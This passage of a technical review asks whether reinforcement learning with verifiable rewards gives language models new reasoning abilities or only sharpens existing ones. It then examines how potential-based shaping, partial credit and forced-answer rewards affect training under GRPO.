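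The gains with one attempt were often very large. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL-1.5B solved 96% in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. ProRL-1.5B kept its lead on a few tasks, including one called boxnet, where it solved 49% with 16,384 attempts and the starting model solved 35%. On a leg-counting task, ProRL-1.5B solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

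The AIME results in this study are much less informative. With 8,192 attempts per problem, an earlier version of ProRL solved 83.3% of AIME 2024, while its starting model solved 93.3%. With that many attempts, a program that guessed whole numbers below 1,000 at random would have a 99.97% chance of hitting each answer. A model can therefore fail on a problem its starting model solved just because its wrong answers are less varied. ProRL's final answers on AIME 2024 did become less varied, as their entropy, a measure of spread, fell from 2.15 to 1.24.

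Across three sets of coding problems, the earlier ProRL gained 16 of the problems and lost 37. This is better evidence of narrowing than any AIME result, because code is harder to get right by luck, since a program has to pass its tests.

Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. These solutions had become less likely on problems that ProRL had lost and more likely on the few olympiad problems it had gained. This suggests that at least some of the losses and gains were more than sampling noise, though it doesn't show how far beyond the model's ability the gained problems had been before training.

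The support argument does not settle what RLVR can add, even if the counts are right. A model can still have a small chance of solving a problem outside its empirical support, and that chance can change as training shifts its sampling distribution.

A bigger gap is that the formula treats each problem as if it had a separate table of probabilities, whereas a network uses the same parameters for every problem. An update after a success on one problem therefore also changes what the model writes on others. If the update makes factoring numbers into primes more reliable, other problems that depend on factoring may become easier, including some that have never produced a rewarded attempt. But a habit that works on most training problems may also displace the unusual approach that another problem needs, so a model can lose the ability to solve some problems even though the formula predicts no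 losses.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

The study by Yue and colleagues is the main source for the view that RLVR adds no new reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with versions that another project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers. The tests were GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also included two models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For code they tested two RL-trained models, and for problems with pictures they trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves. Each base model got the same prompt as its trained counterpart, without worked examples.

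The pass@k curves of the base and trained models crossed on all the mathematics benchmarks, and the results for code and image tasks were similar. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased.

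Yue and colleagues also list which AIME 2024 problems the 7-billion-parameter models solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, random guessing would also solve about 19 on average. Their list for a subset of about 50 coding problems is more persuasive. After training, the model solved one new problem and no longer solved four others.

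Because a model can guess correct answers on AIME, Yue and colleagues asked the base model for answers without any reasoning and discarded the problems it sometimes got right, which left 18. They then read every attempt that reached the correct answer on the hardest of these, those with an average accuracy below 5%. The base model had answered seven of these hardest problems correctly and, setting aside one unclear case, had at least one valid solution to five. The trained model had answered six correctly and had valid solutions to four.

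This is direct evidence that a base model can sometimes reason its way through a hard AIME problem, but it compares only five problems with four, and the solutions were not easy to judge. One of the two solutions published as correct is about the residents of a town who own various items. The model added 195, 367, 562 and 900 and got 1,924 instead of 2,024. It also subtracted 805 instead of 905, the sum of 437 and 468. The errors cancelled, and the model reached the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so a lenient reader might accept the solution, but a strict one would not.

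Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the text's tokens, so a lower value means better prediction. For each of two AIME 2024 problems, Yue and colleagues generated 16 solutions with the base model and 16 with the trained model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was about as low as on the more predictable of its own solutions. They conclude that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning paths.

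The test would probably miss the kind of novelty that matters most. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token solution introduces the decisive idea, the base model gives that token a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the rest is routine. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%, although the base model would almost never write it. Low perplexity shows that the trained model writes in a way familiar to the base model, but the base model may still be very unlikely to have the idea. Two problems are also too few to support a general claim.

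To test whether GRPO itself was the cause, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The algorithms differ mainly in how they evaluate an attempt. For example, PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, while RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
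|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |

All six algorithms greatly improved one-attempt accuracy and left the 256-attempt score almost unchanged. On the Omni-MATH test, their one-attempt accuracy was still at least 41 points below the base model's 256-attempt score, so they fell well short even at making the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The table is weaker evidence that RLVR shrinks the set of problems a model can solve, because with 256 attempts three of the algorithms scored slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500.

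The shrinkage came with longer training. Between step 150, the source of the GRPO figures in the table, and step 450, the 256-attempt score on the Omni-MATH test fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. Over the same steps, one-attempt accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the test, so the model was mostly getting better at the 2,000 problems it was repeatedly trained on. The total can fall even if the model solves some new problems, so these figures don't rule out that training created some new ability.

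Other changes to the training did not solve the problem. Using 32 attempts per group instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty left one-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although a penalty for moving away from the base model might be expected to raise it. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts, so reduced variety explains only part of the loss.

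DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts, whereas the base model overtook the RL-trained Oat-Zero as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce reasoning patterns that RLVR can't.

Wu and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised learning on written solutions or DAPO. With 256 attempts on OlympiadBench, supervised training gained 49 problems and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. On Minerva, DAPO led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt but trailed by 55.2% to 66.9% with 256. This contrast fits how supervised training updates the model, since a written solution can push it towards tokens that it would almost never have chosen itself.

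### How far sampling gets without training

If RLVR only made a model favour its own best answers, a better way of choosing among those answers might work as well. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* without changing the model. They raised the base model's probability for each complete text to a power α greater than 1 and sampled from the resulting distribution. When α is 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

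Lowering the sampling temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose one first step leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With α at 2, sharpening whole solutions gives the first step a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the first is more likely. Sharpening the steps gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the second is more likely. Sampling from the sharpened whole texts therefore favours steps that lead to one likely continuation over steps that lead to many less likely ones.

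Calculating these probabilities for all possible texts isn't feasible, so Karan and Du's program writes a stretch of text, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It compares the two versions by their likelihood under the base model, correcting for how likely each was to be proposed. It keeps the new version if it scores better, and sometimes when it scores worse. It repeats this several times before moving on to the next stretch. The program never checks whether an answer is correct.

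Karan and Du tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. It nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, whose problems resemble those used in the GRPO training, and beat GRPO on programming problems and general requests. It also did better than GRPO when given many attempts. On tasks like these, a large gain in one-attempt accuracy is therefore not evidence of a new ability, because the model could achieve much of that gain without the training by using more computation per answer.

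### Gains from meaningless rewards

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can become substantially more accurate even when the rewards are random or wrong. Random rewards should teach a model nothing if rewards work by teaching it which answers are correct. *Reasoning or Memorization?* used three random or wrong rewards: a coin toss, a reward of 1 for incorrect answers and 0 for correct ones, and a reward for matching the model's most common answer on problems where that answer was wrong.

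Contamination is one explanation for the gains, since a small change in a model's behaviour might be enough to bring out memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the gains to parts of the network that it links to memorised answers. However, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes its conclusion, since a model could also improve on such questions by reasoning.

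*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that had no known overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. It found that random rewards combined with clipping mainly change the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens.

Clipping can make even random rewards strengthen what the model already prefers, because it stops their upward and downward pushes from cancelling out. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, a positive advantage no longer raises it, but a negative one still lowers it. If ε is 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Only less likely tokens can get the extra downward push.

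These results show that a higher score after RLVR is not enough to prove that the model learned from the rewards, especially with Qwen2.5-Math, which many studies in this field use. Correct rewards may still be useful. A fair experiment would include a second run with random rewards and count only the improvement beyond what that run achieves.

### Looking for change inside the network

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* looked for signs of learning in the network's internal activity. It tested OLMo-2-1B on grade-school math problems from GSM8K at 13 checkpoints during RLVR. The researchers took problems the model had solved and planted an arithmetic error in an early step, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal activity whether the text contained an error.

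For this kind of error, the probe's score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for the other two kinds of error also showed no clear trend. A similar probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did hardly better than chance during the reasoning steps.

The evidence is too narrow to support the researchers' conclusion that RLVR did not change the model's reasoning. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so they could not detect any change before then. One-attempt accuracy rose by only 3.3 points afterwards, so there was little learning left to detect. A model could also find better solutions without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

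The study also found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and presents this as proof that the knowledge was already there. The starting figure shows that the model could already reach a correct answer to most of the problems. But the rise, about three of the 128 problems tested, can't show that the model could already solve those three. If the rise is more than noise, it suggests that the model gained the ability to solve them during training.

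### Likely answers and correct answers

Most of the evidence for sharpening doesn't show whether rewarding correctness does anything that favouring likely answers would not. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested this directly by running the same RL procedure with different rewards. In one version, the reward was 1 for a correct answer. In another, it was the text's log-probability under the base model, so the model learned to produce the base model's most likely outputs.

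The table shows one-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Power sampling is Karan and Du's method. Beam search is an older way of looking for likely texts that keeps the few most likely partial texts as it writes.

| Method | MATH500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, no training | 58.3% | 23.0% |
| Power sampling with α = 4, no training | 65.8% | 30.7% |
| Beam search, no training | 69.2% | 24.6% |
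| Trained to write likely texts, stopped early | 63.5% | 25.2% |
| Trained to write likely texts, final checkpoint | 19.6% | 10.4% |
| Trained on correct answers, final checkpoint | 66.9% | 27.2% |

On these easier tests, sampling methods that never checked an answer did as well as training on correct answers. Beam search beat it on MATH500, and power sampling beat it on Minerva. These results support Karan and Du.

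Training on likelihood improved the model at first, but then its performance collapsed. This happened because the probability of a text is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. A careless reply of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about one in a million. A careful solution of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of about 7 in a trillion. The most likely text is therefore often short and bad. Mittal and colleagues found that replies became shorter while the likelihood reward kept rising. The collapse disappeared when they held the length of the training texts constant.

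The collapse alone is weak evidence against the sharpening view, because nobody claims that RLVR searches for the single most likely text, and the failure depends on a quirk of text length. The results on harder problems are stronger evidence. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another 2025 competition, training on correct answers beat every form of sharpening. Power sampling and beam search did worse than ordinary sampling.

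Two problems may weaken the comparison with power sampling. All three models in the study had already been instruction-tuned, which may have sharpened them and left less for sampling to add. The sampler may also have worked poorly. With α at 1, it should reproduce ordinary sampling, but it scored 47.7% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared with 58.3% for ordinary sampling.

A correctness reward would plausibly help most on hard problems. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, the right one with probability 0.3 and another wrong one with probability 0.1. Sharpening this distribution by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling lowers the right answer's probability to about 6%, because sharpening increases the probability of the answer that was already most likely. A correctness reward can instead bring the right answer's probability close to 100%.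 The most likely answer is usually right on easy problems, so the two methods have similar effects there, but it is often wrong on AIME.

Mittal and colleagues therefore have a good case that RLVR does more than make a model give its most likely answers more often. But this is not creation in the sense used here, because the model in the example could already give the right answer in three attempts out of ten. They also found that training on correct answers raised pass@k above the base model's at the numbers of attempts they tested, whereas the curves of Yue and colleagues crossed. That result could reflect new abilities, but it is an average over problems, so it could equally come from problems like B, which the base model already solves occasionally.

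## What a shaped reward adds

Reward shaping gives credit for getting closer to a solution, so it is an obvious thing to try on problems like C, which the model almost never solves. But the extra reward can also teach behavior that doesn't serve the goal. In a classic case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its destination, and it learned to ride in circles, earning the reward each time it approached. According to a 1999 theorem, one kind of shaping avoids this problem, but it has almost no effect under GRPO.

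### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

The safe kind starts from a potential, which is a score Φ(s) for every state s. For a language model, a state is the problem plus the text written so far, and the potential might estimate how close that text is to a solution. When the model goes from state s to state s′ by writing another step, the training program adds this to the reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

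The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding F to the reward never changes which way of acting is best.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along one attempt, which passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

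The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on, leaving only γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero once the attempt is over, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the attempt started, not on what the model did, so it changes the value of every way of acting by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

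Suppose γ is 1 and an attempt starts at a potential of 0.2, rises to 0.5, falls to 0.4, rises to 0.9 and then ends, where the potential is 0. The extra rewards are +0.3, −0.1, +0.5 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2. Any other route from the same start gives the same total. The cyclist would gain nothing from circling, because riding away would lose as much reward as riding back gained. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that did not have this form.

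According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential-based shaping is the only addition to the reward that keeps the best ways of acting the same whatever the rules of the environment. Other additions may also keep them the same in a particular case, but they aren't guaranteed to.

### The same shaping under GRPO

GRPO normally scores a whole attempt and compares it with the group. With γ at 1 and a potential of zero at the end, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every attempt's score. Because all the attempts start from the same problem, this shifts every score and the group average by the same amount. The standard deviation doesn't change, so neither do the advantages. If all eight attempts failed, the advantages are still zero.

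A finer method would credit each step only with the rewards that come after it. From step t onwards, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s_t), so a step taken in state s_t gets the final reward minus Φ(s_t). Suppose the potential is the chance of success from that point. If the model reaches a correct answer, a step taken in a state with a 0.9 chance of success gets +0.1, while one taken in a state with a 0.1 chance gets +0.9. The amount subtracted is the same whichever token the model writes next, so it doesn't change how the possible next tokens compare with one another.

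Write π(a|s) for the probability of token a in state s, and ∇ for the change in the network's parameters that most increases a quantity. The average contribution of the potential to the update is then

−Φ(s) · Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −Φ(s) · ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities of all the next tokens always add up to 1, and no change to the network can increase that sum. Statisticians call a term like this a baseline. It makes individual updates less noisy if Φ is a good estimate, so training may need fewer attempts, but the average direction of the update stays the same. (This is exact for the basic gradient method. GRPO's scaling and clipping disturb it somewhat.)

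On problem C, where practically every attempt fails, a partial solution with a potential of 0.3 gives its next token a credit of −0.3. The update lowers that token's probability, but any other token would have received the same credit, so the updates cancel over many attempts. The bonus for reaching a promising state has no net effect, because the later steps subtract it again.

Potential-based shaping can do more for learners that estimate the value of each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for these learners, shaping has the same effect as using the potential to set the initial estimates, so a good potential gives them a head start. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it doesn't get this benefit.

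A shaped reward can therefore teach a language model something from failed attempts only if it violates the theorem's conditions, and then the goal is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

### Partial credit

The simplest way to break the rules is to let the model keep its final potential. If the potential is the share of tests a program passes, the extra rewards then add up to the final share minus a constant, which is ordinary partial credit.

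Suppose four programs fail, passing 0, 2, 5 and 5 of ten tests. An all-or-nothing reward gives all four 0, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Partial credit gives them 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.3, so the advantages before scaling are −0.3, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.212 gives −1.41, −0.47, +0.94 and +0.94. The update then moves the model towards the two programs that passed five tests.

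With this scaling, passing a single extra test can count for as much as a full solution. If the four programs pass 4, 5, 5 and 5 tests, their advantages are −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 and +0.58. GRPO would produce the same advantages for one failure and three perfect solutions under the all-or-nothing reward.

Partial credit can also change which kind of program a model learns to write. Suppose a model can write a cautious program, which always passes nine of ten tests, or an ambitious one, which passes all ten with probability 0.3 and otherwise passes two. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the ambitious program gets an average reward of 0.3 and the cautious one gets nothing. Under partial credit, the cautious program gets 0.9 and the ambitious one averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Training with partial credit would therefore teach the model to write the cautious program, which never solves the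 problem. A model that could reliably write a perfect program would get the highest score under either reward. The two rewards conflict for models that cannot yet solve the problem reliably, which are the models shaping is supposed to help.

The conflict persists after the first success. If four programs pass 0, 9, 9 and 10 of 10 tests, the all-or-nothing reward gives the perfect program an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. With partial credit, the perfect program gets +0.74 and the two near misses get +0.49 each, so the update strengthens each of these two wrong programs about two-thirds as much as the right one.

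A program can earn partial credit for passing half its tests, but an AIME answer is either right or wrong. If the correct answer is 244, an answer of 243 may come from worse reasoning than an answer of 17. Partial credit in mathematics therefore has to be based on the reasoning, which is much harder to score.

### Programs that pass most tests for the wrong reason

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems and kept everything except the reward the same. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem. The scores below are for 403 test problems.

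| Model and algorithm | 1 attempt, all-or-nothing | 1 attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

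Partial credit sped up learning at first in the main GRPO run, but the advantage faded. With 16 attempts, partial credit ended with seven to nine fewer problems solved in all four comparisons. Four results in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that partial credit does harm, but better evidence that it doesn't make many more problems solvable. On the training problems, the first model solved 2,650 under both rewards and failed 774 under both. It solved only 97 under just one of the rewards, 52 with one and 45 with the other.

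A shortage of intermediate scores does not explain this, since 47% of attempts in the groups that produced any signal passed some tests but not all. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the updates made correct programs more likely. They took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed and for which DeepSeek-R1 could write a correct program. After one small update using partial credit, the correct program's probability had barely changed on average. It clearly rose when they added a reworded correct program to the group.

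Within a group, some failed programs pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away. One problem asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid into an enormous number and divided by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and fixing it would have required a different algorithm. Another attempt failed every test because of a logical error, but it needed only a repair. Partial credit made the model more likely to write programs like the first and less likely to write programs like the second, even though the second was closer to the right method.

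To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those a small patch might fix and those built on the wrong approach. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. In 116 of these (36%), a program with the wrong approach passed more tests than every fixable one. In 225 of the 392, the update strengthened at least one program with the wrong approach while weakening at least one fixable program.

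By the same figures, the fixable program passed at least as many tests in 64% of the mixed groups, so the number of tests passed is a poor guide but still has some use. The measurement of the update may also be too strict, since it tracked only one correct program per problem and the update could have made another more likely. Still, the measurement fits the final scores. Increasing partial credit leads to a full solution when the programs that pass more tests are also easier to correct. If the tests are mostly easy cases, a brute-force program can reach a score that no small change will improve.

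### Puzzles that the model had never solved

Partial credit did much better in an experiment where the model started with no successes. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a collection of programming problems called DELTA. Part of it adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. In the HAS family of puzzles, a factory must accept the robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

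Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. If that result covers the 100 test puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Training with the all-or-nothing reward did not improve the model. With partial credit for each test, the partial scores rose for about 100 steps and then stopped improving, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test.

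Sun and colleagues succeeded by training the model on partial credit first and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of perfect programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply. By the end, the model solved nearly every test puzzle. They call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden success after a long period without visible progress.

The number of attempts helps explain the delay. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 attempts. If only 1 in 10,000 had succeeded, the training would still have had about 35 successes to reinforce. All the puzzles in the family need similar programs, so whatever the model learned from one success would have helped with the rest. The warm-up only had to make the first successes likely enough to occur, not teach the model to solve the puzzles.

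This is the best evidence so far that a shaped reward can help create an ability in the sense used here. The model could not solve these problems in 128 attempts at each before this training, but afterwards it solved nearly all of them with programs that passed every test, which guessing would not explain. Partial credit changed the goal of training only for the first stretch, and the switch restored the original goal before the model learned to write programs that pass only most of the tests.

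The ability is narrow, though, and the method does not always work. On a harder family called PREPEND, partial scores rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a perfect program. The model also mastered HAS without partial credit, after practising on simpler puzzles and then on a different family about recognising colour patterns. Practice on equally difficult puzzles about numbers did not help.

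Li and colleagues tried the same order of rewards, with partial credit for the first 256 of 768 updates. The result was 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, practically the same as with the all-or-nothing reward throughout. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of the training problems, so they earned the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The problems also came from general collections, where a first success on one hard problem may not help much with the next. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about large mixed collections, in which training returns to any one hard problem too rarely to reinforce a breakthrough on it.

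### Credit for single steps

Mathematics problems have no test cases to count, so researchers try to score the steps of the reasoning. One way is to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. This needs many labelled examples, and the model being trained may learn to write steps that score well even when they are wrong. Another way, which takes less work, is to interrupt the reasoning, make the model answer at once, and measure how often it is right.

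Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, used the second way. Their training program cuts each attempt into about eight segments, at places where the model was unsure which token to write next. At each cut it has the model give a final answer several times, in at most 16 tokens, and the share of correct answers becomes the potential Φ. The credit for a segment k that takes the model from state s_k to state s_(k+1) is

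A_k = R + 0.3 × [γ_k Φ(s_(k+1)) − Φ(s_k)]

where R is 1 if the attempt ended in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The discount γ_k is close to 1 for a short segment and falls to 0.9 for a long one.

The bracket resembles the theorem's F, but each segment keeps the credit for its own progress, and later segments do not cancel it. Suppose an attempt fails, but one short segment raised the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.5. That segment gets a credit of about 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.12, so the model can learn from a failed attempt. The varying discount is a second departure from the theorem. A long segment that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04 before scaling, instead of 0.1. This departure is deliberate. Ai and colleagues accept that it changes the best policy because they want shorter solutions. They instead prove a weaker guarantee, that a correct attempt always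 collects more total reward than an incorrect one as long as the factor of 0.3 stays below 0.5.

The table gives one-attempt accuracy on AIME. MRT, or Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, is an earlier method that also uses forced answers.

| Starting model | Test | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 34.7% | 33.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 27.5% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
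| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 38.6% | 41.3% | 45.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 39.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 71.3% | 70.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 65.8% | 66.3% | 67.1% |

SHAPE beat GRPO in every comparison, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, and its solutions were 17% to 33% shorter. The largest gain equals about two AIME problems per attempt, and the smallest less than half a problem. These are all one-attempt scores, so they can't show whether SHAPE solved any problem that had been beyond the model's ability. Part of the gain may come from more attempts finishing within the 32,000-token limit. On hard problems, a noticeable number of the GRPO model's attempts reached that limit, probably because of repetitive loops, and SHAPE largely eliminated such attempts.

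A more basic reason to doubt that this kind of credit can create abilities on AIME is that the potential is the model's own chance of answering correctly if it stops now. On a problem far beyond the model, that chance is close to zero at every cut, and so are the differences between cuts. A good first move, such as choosing the right substitution, earns nothing if the model still can't give the answer in the next 16 tokens. Forced answers therefore detect progress only when the model is already close to the answer, whereas the tests in DELTA, which came from outside the model, could detect progress that the model could not yet turn into a solution.

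### Rewarding confidence that builds gradually

*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from forced answers and a small gain on AIME. The paper looks at models that settle on an answer early and use the rest of the chain of thought to justify it.

To detect premature confidence, they cut each chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, had the model answer several times at each point, and recorded how often those answers matched its final one. If they matched often from the start, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer. Another model, o3-mini, searched the reasoning for logical flaws. On a common-sense test, it found 0.47 flaws per solution when confidence was premature and 0.17 when confidence grew gradually. On graduate-level science questions, the relative difference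 was much smaller, 2.78 against 2.50.

For training, Gai and colleagues changed the measurement. They used six cuts and compared the forced answers with the correct answer instead of the model's own. The result is therefore no longer a measure of confidence. It is the chance of being right if stopped at that point, which is the same quantity as SHAPE's potential, and it needs the answer key that ordinary RLVR already uses. (Rewards based only on a model's confidence raise different problems.) If c₀ is this chance at the start, c₂₀ the chance after 20% of the reasoning, and so on, the training program subtracts the following from the attempt's advantage:

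P = η × (0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀)

The number η sets the strength of the shaping. A model that would have answered correctly at every cut gets no bonus, because the terms cancel. A model that would have been wrong at the first three cuts and right at the last three gets a bonus of 0.9η. A model that would have been right at 60% and 80% but ended with a wrong answer still gets 0.4η.

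Rearranged, the bonus equals η times a weighted total of the five changes from one cut to the next, with weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the weights were equal, only the difference between the end and the start would remain. The bonus departs from the theorem because the weights are unequal, which makes progress in the middle worth more than progress at either end. When two attempts are both correct, training therefore favors the one that found the answer halfway through, whereas a reward for correct answers alone would be the same for both.

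| Test | Starting model | Attempts | GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easier | Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Countdown, harder | Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Countdown, harder | Qwen2.5-3B | 128 | 24.0% | 81.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| 500 hard competition problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 32.2% | 35.1% |
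| 500 hard competition problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 512 | 59.1% | 61.3% |

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as combining 467, 55 and 524 to make 936. HMMT is a mathematics competition for school students.

The 42.0-point gain on Countdown is for one attempt and the 6.6-point gain on AIME is for 64, and they come from different models. The gap between them is therefore not good evidence that shaping works on toy problems but reaches its limit on real ones. Both gains are also measured against GRPO rather than the model before training, so they don't show whether the shaped model learned to solve new problems or only kept the ability to solve some that were lost under GRPO.

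On AIME, the score rises from 11 problems to 13. GRPO hardly changed the 64-attempt score of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same test. If the same was true of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, shaping put it about two problems ahead of its starting point, which could easily be luck. HMMT also shows a gain of two problems, but Gai and colleagues used HMMT scores to choose which checkpoint to test, so that result probably overstates the method's benefit. The 500 competition problems are a better test, and the gain there with 512 attempts was 2.2 points, or 11 problems.

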